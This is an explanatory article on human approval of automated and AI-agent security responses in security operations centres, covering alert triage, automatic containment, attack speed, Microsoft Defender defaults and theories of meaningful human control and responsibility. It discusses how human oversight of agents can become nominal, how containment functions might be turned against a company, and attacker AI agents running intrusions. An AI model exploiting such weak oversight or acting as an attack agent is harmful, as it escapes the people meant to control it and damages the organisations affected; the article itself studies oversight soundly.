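# Human approval of automated security decisions: control, reversibility and accountability

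## Security operations, automated response and the approval step

In human approval of automated security decisions, software proposes an action against a suspected cyberattack, such as cutting a computer off from the network, and a person accepts or rejects the action before it runs. The approval step is the point at which the software waits, and the approver is the person who decides. Organisations use this arrangement because software reacts faster than their staff, but its mistakes can stop ordinary work. Approval is one part of the daily work of a security operations centre.

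### What a security operations centre does

A security operations centre, or SOC, is the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks and responds to them. *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the American not-for-profit research company MITRE, recommends a written charter, signed by executives, that gives the SOC the authority to make changes. Without one, an analyst who disconnects the finance department's server at night is acting without authorisation. An approver therefore passes on authority that executives have granted.

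Security operations start with logs, the records that computers, firewalls and login services keep of their activity. A SIEM (security information and event management) platform gathers the logs, compares them with rules and a baseline of normal activity, and raises an alert when something looks wrong. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes events from incidents. An event is anything observable, such as a login or a software update. An incident is an occurrence that actually or imminently endangers information or systems, or that breaks the law or the organisation's security rules.

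Very few alerts turn out to be incidents. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild, 2026) puts the load of a standard SOC at 10,000 to 100,000 alerts a day. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) cites a measurement from one large SOC in which only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. At that rate, 100,000 alerts contain ten real ones. A filter that caught 99% of the real alerts and wrongly let through 1% of the rest would pass on about ten real alerts and a thousand false ones, or a hundred false alarms for each real alert. An alert from an accurate detector can therefore still be more likely false than true, and statisticians call the failure to allow for this the base-rate fallacy.

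Triage is the first step, in which an analyst checks whether an alert reflects a real incident and estimates how severe and urgent it is. In many SOCs, junior (Tier 1) analysts do triage, Tier 2 analysts investigate, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for attackers that no alert has revealed. Investigation reconstructs what happened, including which machines and accounts the attacker used, in what order, and what let the attacker in. Containment stops the attack from spreading, for instance by moving a computer to an isolated network. Eradication removes what the attacker left behind. Recovery restores systems from clean backups, rebuilds machines, changes passwords and confirms that everything works again. Nelson and colleagues note that recovery now often takes weeks or months.

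Containment often cannot wait for the investigation to finish, even though these stages are nominally sequential. Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) argue in *BlueSTAR*, a paper on an autonomous defence system of that name, that the best moment to act almost never comes when certainty is highest, because by then the attacker has moved on. Acting earlier means acting on weaker evidence, with more risk of disrupting legitimate work. Most containment approvals happen while the evidence is still weak.

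### Scripts and agents

Automated response is older than AI agents. A SOAR platform (security orchestration, automation and response) runs playbooks, which are fixed scripts that set the actions to follow a given event. Guidance for executives from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025), Australia's cyber security and signals intelligence agency, gives the example of isolating the source of the event. The agency's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) warns that a badly configured platform may mistake a regular user's behaviour for an incident, isolate it and disrupt services. Still, staff can read, debate and test a playbook before it is used. According to *Agentic AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), the platform lacks the reasoning that precedes and justifies a response. Analysts still do that reasoning.

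An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out several steps with tools. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Signals Directorate with American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies, describes an agent as a language model combined with tools, outside data, memory and planning workflows. A shorter notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) explains that people set the goals and permissions, but the goal may be loose, and the agent adapts its steps to results and can create subtasks. *AgentSOC* (2026) describes a design for a SOC in which software assembles each response from small actions (ending a login session, restricting privileges, requiring a second login factor, quarantining access, or only monitoring) to suit the situation instead of following a fixed template.

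Boboila and colleagues combined a scripted responder and a language model in one system and ran it on two live practice networks against seven attack sequences. The script handles threats in a fixed order: threats to physical equipment first, then an attacker's movement between machines, then compromised accounts, then malicious certificates. When an attacker kept returning with the same stolen credential, the script ended the session each time and would have gone on doing so indefinitely. The language model had a record of the earlier actions and moved on to containing the credential itself. However, the script has a bounded response time and keeps working when the model is unavailable. The model can only choose from a fixed list of actions, but it decides which to take, against what, and when.

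Staff can review a playbook before any attack, with time to think. But nobody has reviewed the particular combination of actions that an agent puts together at night, so the approver may be the first person to see it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies point out that agents can produce different actions even from prompts that look identical.

### One approval, from alert to execution

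SENTINEL-RL, built by Vallabhaneni and colleagues at Indiana University, is a useful example because they describe each stage and report how long most of them take. The system uses login records to look for an intruder who is already inside the network and moving between machines with stolen credentials. If one computer starts more than 25 logins within ten seconds, a simple counter passes on the computer's identity and the time window.

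The software then retrieves a map of logins around that computer, out to two steps away, and a neural network compresses the map into 64 numbers. A separately trained model, the policy, uses those numbers to choose whether to examine the security software on the machines, the user directory, threat intelligence or the firewall next. It may give a verdict only after it has corroborating evidence from at least two sources. One language model checks that the proposal cites enough evidence. Another writes the plain-language explanation that the approver reads, so the explanation comes from a different model than the one that made the choice.

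The approver's dashboard shows the explanation, a diagram of the network, the recommended action and a button. The incident ticket includes a script for reversing the action and, for severe measures, a report on a simulation of the action on a copy of the network. In tests on attacks with known answers, about nine in ten of the system's positive verdicts were correct.

When the analyst approves an action, the response platform sends the command to the tool that enforces it, such as the security program on a laptop or the directory that holds user accounts. The system also records the analyst's identity, the evidence, the model version and the time in a log that nobody can later edit. *AgentSOC* adds a dry run between approval and full execution. In every design, approval alone does not prove that the action worked. In Boboila and colleagues' setting, defenders learn whether an action succeeded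 only from later data, at least one detection cycle later.

Vallabhaneni and colleagues report a median of 6.3 seconds for a full cycle, which they describe in their summary as including human approval. However, their breakdown of that time ends when the recommendation appears on the screen. It includes 3.78 seconds for writing the explanation but no time for a person to read it, which they did not measure.

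### In the loop and on the loop

A human is in the loop when no action runs until a person approves it, and on the loop when actions run automatically while a person watches and can intervene. If the person does nothing, the action goes ahead only under the second arrangement.

In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told organisations to set approval points for higher-risk activities and to keep live monitoring and a means of halting agents. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026), an Australian government body, describes authorised staff who watch a system in real time, adjust what it does, and pause or stop it. This is a human on the loop, although the agency does not use the term. Nelson and colleagues accept some automatic containment but also want incident handlers to be able to choose containment actions themselves, which is a wider power than approving or rejecting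 what the software proposes.

Real systems mix these arrangements, and even their designers can be unclear about which actions need human approval. Vallabhaneni and colleagues state in one place that no change to infrastructure happens until a person clicks to approve it. Elsewhere they let reversible steps, such as quarantining an inbox, run automatically after an internal check, and require a click for measures such as disconnecting a computer.

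The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, must decide which actions need approval. *AgentSOC* sends plans with a high projected impact to analysts and lets lower-risk ones proceed automatically. People can set the threshold in such a design, but if the software projects the impact and wrongly puts it below the threshold, no analyst will see the plan.

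### A suspicion at 2 a.m.

Suppose a company has 40,000 computers and one analyst on the night shift. At 2 a.m. an agent finds signs of ransomware, malicious software that encrypts files so criminals can demand money for the key. A laptop in the sales department is rapidly rewriting files, and an administrator's account has just logged in to it. The agent proposes to (a) isolate the laptop, (b) disable the administrator's account and (c) send all 40,000 computers a rule that blocks the suspicious program.

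The activity may be innocent. For example, the administrator could be installing a new backup tool overnight, and backup tools also read, encrypt and rewrite files in bulk.

In that case, (a) disconnects one person's laptop from the network. If the owner is asleep, the analyst can reconnect it before anyone notices, but the disconnection matters more if the owner is on call for an urgent customer. Boboila and colleagues class isolating a computer as a temporary action, which someone must remember to lift, whereas Vallabhaneni and colleagues list disconnecting one among the irreversible measures. Much depends on which machine is disconnected. Disconnecting a sales laptop affects one person, while disconnecting the server that translates names into network addresses can affect the whole company.

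Action (b) locks out the administrator halfway through the installation. It may also cut off other systems that log in automatically under the same account. The extreme case is the domain Administrator, the master account of a Windows network. Boboila and colleagues point out that its password sits in service settings, scheduled tasks and saved sessions across the network, and that there is no reliable way to list all those places in time. Staff also use this account to recover the network. They conclude that no autonomous system can safely reset its password. Disabling the account would break those services and tasks the next time they tried to log in. But if the suspicion is right, leaving the account open lets the attacker straight back in.

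At a minimum, action (c) stops the backup tool on every machine that already runs it. If the rule is slightly too broad and also matches a component of ordinary software, the fault reaches every office at about the same time. If it disables even one computer in a hundred, 400 people cannot work in the morning, and some of those machines may need repair by hand.

Proposals (a) to (c) all rest on the same evidence, but they differ in how much the company would lose if that evidence misled the agent.

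### Who answers for it

Suppose the analyst approves every action, and the flagged activity turns out to have come from the backup tool. By morning, people are asking who answers for the damage, and they may mean quite different things by that question.

Accountability is the duty to explain and justify a decision to someone who can impose consequences. The analyst owes an explanation to the head of the SOC, who owes one to the executives who back its charter. A person can owe an explanation without having done anything wrong. Explaining a decision is harder when several agents share a task. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that scattered decisions and fragmented logs can hide which component caused an error.

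Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or credit. It usually depends on what the person knew or should have known and whether they could have acted otherwise. An analyst who had twenty seconds and one paragraph to read may have a lot to explain but deserve little blame. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when a harm seems to call for someone to answer for it but nobody meets the usual conditions for blame.

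Legal liability means being required by law to pay compensation, accept a penalty or put things right. An employer can be liable for what an employee did, and some areas of law impose liability without fault. Under the joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, organisations should define legal accountability and ownership of risk in their policies for agents.

The log will record when the analyst clicked, say 2:04 a.m., but not why. An analyst who remembered last week's notice about a new backup tool could have isolated the laptop, rejected the other two actions and phoned the administrator. Another might have accepted all three because the agent is usually right, and on most nights that would have looked like good judgement. The software had already found the evidence, chosen the actions and written the justification for them, so it is unclear what the approver's click adds.

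## Why security teams let machines act without waiting

The approver's click adds at least a delay, and the main argument for automatic containment is that attackers now need very little time.

### How fast attacks spread

Breakout time is the time an intruder takes to get from the first computer to a second one on the same network. Isolating one machine may end the attack before breakout, but afterwards defenders also have to find out where else the intruder went. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) put the average breakout time for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) gives CrowdStrike's earlier averages as 1 hour 58 minutes in its 2018 report and 48 minutes in its 2025 report. An approval that takes ten minutes uses about a third of a 29-minute breakout time.

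Data theft has sped up too. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) covers more than 750 cases that the security company Palo Alto Networks responded to between October 2024 and September 2025. In the fastest 25% of intrusions, attackers began stealing data within 72 minutes of getting in, compared with 285 minutes a year earlier.

Some criminals specialise in breaking in and then pass their access to a second group, which may deploy ransomware. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, in cases investigated by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the initial infection. A SOC that used to have hours to handle a minor malware alert may now have no time at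 all, and Kutscher advises treating such alerts as urgent. However, hand-offs occurred in only 9% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

Attackers also use AI agents. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Columbus that a human attacker issues dozens of commands an hour and an agent about 1,500. At that rate, an agent could issue 250 commands while a defender waits ten minutes for approval. In July 2026 an agent completed a whole attack on one of Amazon's decoy systems in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. In an Argentine healthcare network, another agent changed tactics 29 seconds after the defences blocked its first attempt. Meyers now calls CrowdStrike's old response rule "kind of dead". The rule was to detect an intrusion in one minute, investigate it in ten and fix it within sixty.

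These figures come from companies that sell faster detection and response. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, points out that each company sees only its own cases. Many intrusions are also slow. Kutscher reports that the median time attackers spent inside a network before detection rose from 11 to 14 days in 2025, and was 122 days in espionage cases. Ten minutes of human review makes little difference when an intrusion has already gone undetected for that long.

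Even in a fast attack, waiting for someone to click "approve" may be a small part of the delay. In September 2026, AI agents carried out most of an attack on the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, a non-profit run by volunteers. Columbus reports that detection took 19 minutes, the first response another 19 hours, and containment nine hours more. The volunteers had to meet in person and write a containment plan. A faster way to approve actions would hardly have helped them, but a containment action prepared and authorised in advance might have.

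### Too many alerts, too few analysts

For some SOCs, alert volume is a stronger reason to automate than speed. At 10,000 alerts a day, the low end of the range for a standard SOC, spending one minute on each alert takes 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts. Few organisations could staff that, so software has to close or group most alerts before a person sees them.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, asked 25 security practitioners from 17 organisations what they would hand over to language models. The participants were seven analysts, nine security engineers, six managers or security chiefs, and three red teamers, who test defences by attacking them. The interviews took place between January 2025 and April 2026 and lasted 79 minutes on average. Participants listed possible uses of language models, rated their impact and feasibility, drew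 an ideal workflow and then argued against their own design. Finally, they rated five risks that the researchers had chosen.

Participants disagreed about automated response. One analyst argued that acting late is a bigger risk than acting on a mistaken verdict, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Another thought automated actions were too risky. The security chiefs said they had to automate because they receive so many alerts. One of them, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, already uses a language model to handle part of the response to "impossible traveller" alerts, which flag an account that logs in from two places too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in the time.

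The two analysts may disagree less than it seems, because the first analyst's argument covers only actions that do little harm if mistaken and are easy to reverse.

### Wrongful containment and missed attacks

An automated response can mistakenly stop legitimate work. One SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that a language model kept flagging backups as suspected data theft because they were large, encrypted transfers in the middle of the night. Nobody had given the model the backup schedule. The same manager worried that a wrong verdict could isolate a critical server or block a business partner's domain.

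The other danger is that software dismisses a real attack. Participants feared this more, and in almost all interviews they gave over-reliance the highest risk rating. They thought inexperienced analysts were especially likely to trust a model's suggestion, and that analysts were less likely to check it when rushed or exhausted. A model can also give a coherent explanation for a wrong answer, and analysts may feel less accountable for a decision they share with it. A few participants admitted that they did not always check the output. One security chief said the team had gone from chasing false alarms to missing attacks.

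The interviews recorded opinions and did not measure error rates. The researchers showed participants a list of risks that included over-reliance, which may have made that risk more prominent, although participants had raised concerns before they saw the list. All participants had used language models, most worked in Western Europe, and people interested in the technology were more likely to volunteer.

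Most participants wanted models to err towards false alarms and leave the final check to people. That makes sense when an analyst can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes. It works badly when the software also acts on its alarms, because each extra false alarm may then disconnect someone. If people check every alarm, analysts again have more alerts than they can read.

### Three response policies on 73 simulated attacks

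Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured this trade-off in a simulated organisation with 200 staff and computer systems modelled on those Google has described publicly. Over a day and a half, 73 attacks took place alongside harmless activity that resembled them, such as engineers using emergency privileges during an outage. Detection software raised 114 alerts, or 76 a day, which covered 39 of the attacks. No response policy could contain the other 34, because they had triggered no alerts.

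A language model read each alert and judged it malicious, benign or in need of review, with a stated confidence between 0 and 1. Canale then compared three policies:

- **Human review:** a person reviews every alert, after a delay drawn from a working-hours distribution.
- **Automatic containment:** a malicious verdict with a confidence of at least 0.8 isolates the computer or account at once. A benign verdict closes the alert, and a person reviews the rest.
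- **Strict automatic containment:** the same, but with a confidence of at least 0.95.

Automatic containment took a median of 8.9 minutes, compared with 28.7 for human review, and required 6 reviews a day instead of 76. However, it contained only 17 attacks, while human review contained 32.

The automatic policy contained fewer attacks because it also let the model close alerts. Of the 76 alerts a day, about 16 led to an isolation and 6 went to a person, so the model must have closed around 54. These included most of the false alarms, but also the only alerts on some real attacks. When Canale had two language models judge every alert from the same 73 attacks, one closed every alert on 12 of the 39 detected attacks and the other did so on 17, so analysts would have had no reason to look at those attacks.

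The two medians also cover different sets of attacks. The 8.9-minute median includes only the attacks the policy caught. Attacks that the model dismissed have no containment time, so they cannot raise the median.

This is stronger evidence against automatic dismissal than against automatic isolation. A SOC could let software isolate a computer on a confident verdict and send every other alert to a person. This would avoid automatic dismissals, but people would still have to review about 60 alerts a day, so the SOC would save only a fifth of the work. Canale did not simulate this combination.

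Automatic isolation also made mistakes. Two of the 16 daily actions hit harmless activity, for example by isolating an engineer who was dealing with an outage. The strict policy, which used a higher threshold, took 14 actions a day, of which 1.3 were wrongful. This reduced the share of wrongful actions only from 12.5% to about 9%.

In a real SOC, false alarms would probably account for a larger share of automatic actions. More than half of the simulated alerts pointed to real attacks, and Canale acknowledges that the simulation contains far more attacks than a real organisation would face. The simulation produced about 33 false alarms a day, and the automatic policy acted on two of them, or 6%. At that rate, a SOC with 1,000 false alarms a day would wrongly isolate about 60 computers or accounts daily.

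The comparison may also make the human reviewers look more accurate than they are. Canale accounts for their delay but reports no errors for them, although a tired analyst can also dismiss a real attack. Canale concludes that automatic action suits a narrow set of cases in which confidence is high and a mistake would affect little, with fixed rules that set the model's limits in advance.

### What Microsoft Defender does without approval

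Some SOCs have automatic containment because it came switched on. Microsoft's Defender security products include automatic attack disruption, which, according to Microsoft, can contain a device by blocking communication to and from it, and can suspend an account that an attacker has taken over. Appel, who blogs about Microsoft's security products, says the function is on by default once the customer has the required products and settings in place.

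Microsoft Defender customers sort their computers into groups and choose an automation level for each. Microsoft recommends "Full", which lets Defender deal with threats automatically. At "Semi", some clean-up actions wait for approval, but attack disruption still runs without approval. To exempt a group from automatic containment, the customer has to select "no automated response", which Microsoft advises only for a limited number of devices. A manager could easily choose "Semi" believing that a person will approve every action, and not learn of the exception until Defender cuts off a computer.

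Microsoft used to rely on approval more. It announced in *auto investigation & remediation* that the default for Defender for Endpoint customers who had opted into preview features would change from requiring approval for any clean-up to full automation. SecurityWeek reported that this change would start in February 2021 and that new customers already had the automatic setting. Microsoft's reasons were more accurate malware detection, better automated investigation and the option to undo any clean-up action. Defender for Business also fully automates clean-up on all devices by default, according to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*. Customers can change these defaults.

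Microsoft's *Details and results of an automatic attack disruption action* explains that staff can also undo containment by releasing a device or re-enabling an account once they have dealt with the threat and finished investigating. This lifts the restriction but does not recover the work people missed in the meantime, and some actions have effects that cannot be reversed.

Undoing an action also depends on someone noticing it. Defender labels the incident and the affected accounts, but it emails only staff who have subscribed to notifications. At 2 a.m., with one analyst on shift, a wrongly disabled account may stay disabled until its owner complains.

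Other software can accidentally reverse a containment. Microsoft warns that some companies run scripts that regularly check whether every current employee has a working account. Such a script could re-enable an account that Defender had just disabled and let the attacker back in during the attack.

An attacker might even use the containment function against the company. In May 2026 Microsoft was previewing automatic device isolation as an addition to attack disruption. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) reported a warning in a SANS Institute paper that, under certain conditions, an attacker could use the new function to disable all user accounts. If those included the security team's accounts, the people who could undo the action might not be able to sign in.

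## What an approval must include to count as control

A company that switches off automatic containment brings a person back into the decision, but clicking "approve" does not necessarily give that person control over what happens next. Campaigners and diplomats faced the same problem more than a decade ago, when they began to discuss weapons that select their own targets.

### The fire button

In November 2013, states were about to discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty. In *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), the British non-profit Article 36 asked delegates what would count as "meaningful human control" over an individual attack. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, published by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), credits Article 36 with coining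 the term. The group gave the example of an operator who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. The weapon cannot fire without this operator, so they are in the loop, but they would press the button whatever the target was.

Article 36 also described a weapon that a commander can partly control without approving each strike. A sensor-fused weapon searches an area and strikes the first object that matches a stored pattern, such as the heat of a vehicle's engine. A tractor or a school bus can also match the pattern. The commander chooses where the weapon searches but not which object it strikes. If the area is small and the search short, the commander can find out what else is there before using the weapon.

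In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), the political scientist Heather Roff and Richard Moyes of Article 36 set out what strengthens human control over any technology. They argue that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and that the user needs accurate information about the goal, the technology and the setting. Someone must also be able to intervene in time, which can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and people must face consequences for what they do or fail to do.

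Governments have not turned these ideas into a binding rule or agreed on a test of when control is meaningful. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that a UN expert group affirmed the need for human control and judgment in September 2026, but dropped its references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Earlier that year, the US delegation had refused the words "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. A UN transcript records Turkey's view that the final wording does not require constant direct control. AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that in November states gave themselves until 2028 to work on a possible accord.

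### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility for ordinary actions. In that theory, people control an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia who sees a good reason to help a stranger in the street, but cannot go outside, lacks control because the process doesn't respond to reasons, while someone who acts after brainwashing lacks it because the process isn't their own. The paper treats a machine as part of the process through which people act, and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful control.

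The tracking condition is that the system responds, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. The system includes the operators and their screens as well as the software. It responds to a reason if it would behave differently were the reason different. For containment, tracking requires at least that:

- if the activity were an attack, the system would contain it;
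- if the activity were harmless, the system would leave it alone.

Both conditions must hold across a wide range of situations. Software that works with probabilities can still qualify, but someone has to decide how reliable it must be.

Good results do not prove tracking. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf photographs. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

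The relevant reasons can come from designers or lawmakers as well as the operator, and they can be bad reasons. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control over it and is therefore culpable. People can also disagree about which reasons are relevant, so a head of security who most wants to stop intruders and a sales director who most wants working laptops may judge the same agent differently.

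The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing, programming, operating or deploying the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, both (a) what the system can do and what effects it may have, and (b) that others may legitimately hold that same person responsible for those effects. The name comes from cases such as drunk driving, where the driver may be incapable of control at the moment of the crash, but responsibility traces back to the decision to drink before driving.

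Tracking is harder to achieve when an agent takes many small actions. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, distinguish proximal reasons, which concern the action at hand, from distal reasons, which are the plans, values and duties behind it. In their example, an agent handles a research leader's correspondence. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, but over a week the refusals fall mostly on students, whom she has a duty to supervise. Similarly, a security agent might have a good reason each time it isolates an engineer's computer during an outage, and still slow every major repair that month. An approver who judges each isolation separately may never notice the cumulative effect.

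### Conditions for the person who approves

Tracking and tracing apply to a whole arrangement of people and machines. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask instead what the individual overseer needs in order to reduce risk. They give four conditions:

- Causal power: the person can establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant aspect of the world. In practice, they can change what the system does or what results from it.
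- Epistemic access: the person has sufficient knowledge of their decision situation, including what the system is doing, how they can intervene and what would follow.
- Self-control: the person can decide on any course of action open to them and, having decided, carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: the person's intentions suit the role. An overseer wants to reduce risk while giving suitable weight to other people's interests.

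Their definition of moral responsibility combines causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. The word "sufficient" is deliberately vague because a harmless action requires less knowledge than a dangerous one, and effectiveness comes in degrees.

An action can satisfy tracking and tracing with a useless approver or none at all, for instance if an engineer who understands the software has limited it to cases it handles well. The conditions from Sterz and colleagues are a more direct test of whether the approval itself adds control.

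### The three actions at 2 a.m.

In the earlier example, a new backup tool led an agent to propose three actions: (a) isolating a sales laptop, (b) disabling an administrator's account and (c) sending a blocking rule to all 40,000 computers. If the analyst is alert and conscientious, has a working "reject" button and reads the agent's one-paragraph explanation, then the analyst has self-control and fitting intentions for all three actions and can stop each one before it runs.

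Action (a) falls short on tracking. The agent has mistaken a backup tool for ransomware, and without the duty roster it would propose the same isolation even if the laptop's owner were on call. The analyst is part of the system and can make up for this. If the analyst checks whether the owner is on call and would reject the isolation if so, the outcome depends on that reason. The analyst does not need to know whether the activity is ransomware, as long as they know that the suspicion justifies a short interruption and that the laptop is easy to reconnect.

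Action (b) fails on epistemic access because the analyst has full power to approve or reject it but cannot foresee the results. A phone call can establish whether the administrator is working, but it may not reveal what else depends on the account, and for a domain Administrator account nobody could reliably find out in time. Rejecting the action is also risky, because an attacker may be using the account. Tracing may still succeed through someone else, such as an engineer who knew what the account was for and accepted responsibility for letting the agent disable it.

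Action (c) can fail on tracing. The analyst reads that the rule will block the suspicious program, but a pattern inside the rule determines what it blocks. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out more generally that a user who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in its low-level details. The analyst may assume that engineers tested such rules before letting the agent send them, while the engineers may assume that no analyst would approve an untested rule for the whole company. Then nobody both understands what the rule can do and expects to answer for it. The analyst's causal power is also brief, because one person cannot repair hundreds of computers by hand after the rule has gone out.

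### Approvers who meet only some of the conditions

Some analysts understand a proposal but cannot refuse it. An analyst might recognise the backup tool and click "reject", but the software runs the action after sixty seconds anyway. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option. The analyst lacks causal power, so is neither effective nor morally responsible for the result. An agent that asks only after it has done something irreversible puts the analyst in the same position, and *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* classes this request as notification. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) repeats a legal scholar's warning that such an overseer can become a "liability sponge", who absorbs the blame for failures they could not realistically prevent.

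Lacking a real choice may also affect how overseers see their own role. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one. An analyst who feels this way every night may stop examining the evidence.

A case is harder to judge when the reject button works but pressing it has unwelcome consequences for the person who does so. Sterz and colleagues distinguish pseudo-options from real but unattractive ones, such as halting a production line for no reason. Rejection is still a real option if it only irritates a manager. A threat of dismissal is less clear, because Sterz and colleagues take their idea of self-control from Fischer and Ravizza's theory, which counts coercive threats among the things that can excuse a person. Paperwork can also discourage rejection. Overseers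 who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand because they cannot explain their doubts well. A SOC that demands written reasons for rejections but not for approvals creates this incentive.

Conversely, an analyst may be able to reject the agent's proposed actions without understanding them, like the operator with the fire button. Rejecting everything would stop the agent's mistakes, but it would also stop the correct actions and require no more judgement than approving everything.

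Such an analyst may still be responsible for something they did or failed to do earlier. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare the situation to settling an important matter by tossing a coin, where the people who chose that method cannot blame the coin. They also argue that operators, such as airline pilots, must check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible. An analyst who skipped the training has neglected that duty. If the employer offered no training, or the vendor's design made the check impossible, responsibility traces back to whichever of them was at fault.

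A third analyst approves all three actions without reading anything, and this time the activity really is ransomware. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use a tennis match to show how a correct judgement can fail to track the facts. A viewer sees Roger Federer serve for the Wimbledon title, switches off the television and concludes that he has won. Federer does win this year's final, but the broadcaster was showing the previous year's because rain had interrupted play. The viewer's belief is true and reasonable, but the viewer would have believed the same if Federer had lost. The analyst would also have approved the same actions if the activity had come from a backup tool, so the approval added nothing to tracking. A manager can discover this only from cases in which the analyst should have said no.

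The two accounts disagree about whether an analyst who never opens the evidence is responsible for the outcome. Sterz and colleagues define epistemic access as having sufficient knowledge. Taken literally, this definition excuses the analyst's carelessness, because an analyst who hasn't read the evidence lacks epistemic access and so isn't responsible. Under the tracing condition, the analyst can still be responsible, because the condition requires only being in a position to understand. Responsibility can also trace back to the analyst's earlier decision not to read the evidence.

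Finally, a team may collectively meet the conditions for control even though no single member meets them all. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but leave responsibility for its use to commanders, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. In a SOC, engineers may know that the agent confuses backups with ransomware and expect analysts to notice. The analysts may know that the decision is theirs but think the agent is more accurate than it is. Nobody meets both parts of the tracing condition, which leaves a responsibility gap. Sterz and colleagues let several people share responsibility if each meets the conditions, but for simplicity their definition leaves out group responsibility.

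The one person who approves the action must meet all the conditions, even if the team as a whhas the knowledge, because what the engineers know cannot affect the approval unless it reaches the analyst. A line on the approval screen about the agent's trouble with backups might be enough. An investigator needs records to find out afterwards whether the analyst received that information. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) argues that these records must show who controlled each part of the work, what evidence was available and when someone could have intervened.

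### Managers who sign off expert work

These standards may seem to exceed what people ask of managers. A finance director signs accounts without re-adding the figures, and a factory manager approves an engineer's design without being able to check the calculations. Most people would say both are in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a pilot must rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. Baum and colleagues cite the management writer Peter Drucker, who describes a manager as someone who sets goals and limits beforehand and assesses the results afterwards, without intervening during the work. It is not obvious why a night analyst should need to understand more than a finance director.

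The analyst does not need to repeat the expert's work. Sterz and colleagues require overseers to know only enough for the decision at hand, and allow them to be unsure or ignorant about the rest. The finance director also has relevant knowledge, such as who prepared the accounts, how reliable that person has been and which items usually cause trouble.

When in doubt, a manager can ask a subordinate whether they see why something matters and correct a misunderstanding in conversation, as Baum and colleagues argue. Subordinates also absorb professional norms and unwritten knowledge about the organisation. An AI agent has no comparable background, and a conversation with it may not change how it behaves next time. Its explanations can also be a poor check. In SENTINEL-RL, an analyst who questioned the explanation would not be questioning the model that chose the action.

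Managers also have recourse if the work turns out to be wrong. They can make the accountant explain the error, and the accountant may lose a job or a licence over it. An agent has nothing comparable to lose, though a company might have some recourse against the agent's vendor, depending on their contract. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* lists requirements for work delegated to either an agent or a person, including a limited brief, a record of where the results came from and a way to settle disputes. It also raises the question of whether anyone can independently check that the work is complete.

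This reply leaves room for analysts to rely on an agent in some cases. In one respect an agent's expertise is easier to check than a person's, because a company can run the agent on thousands of past cases and count the errors. An analyst who knows how often the agent is wrong about sales laptops has a good basis for approving action (a). There may be no such record for action (c), which the agent may never have proposed before. The comparison with managers also shows that approval can fall short of control, since a director who signs whatever arrives without asking questions is not in control of the accounts.

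*Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) argues that broad delegation with timely recovery may be more effective oversight than narrow delegation without real inspection. On this view, a SOC that lets the agent isolate sales laptops and has an analyst promptly review the isolations and reverse mistakes could have more control than one whose analyst approves every request without inspecting it. The argument does not extend to action (c), because the rule would reach every office before the analyst reviewed it.

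## What approvers are shown and what they can check

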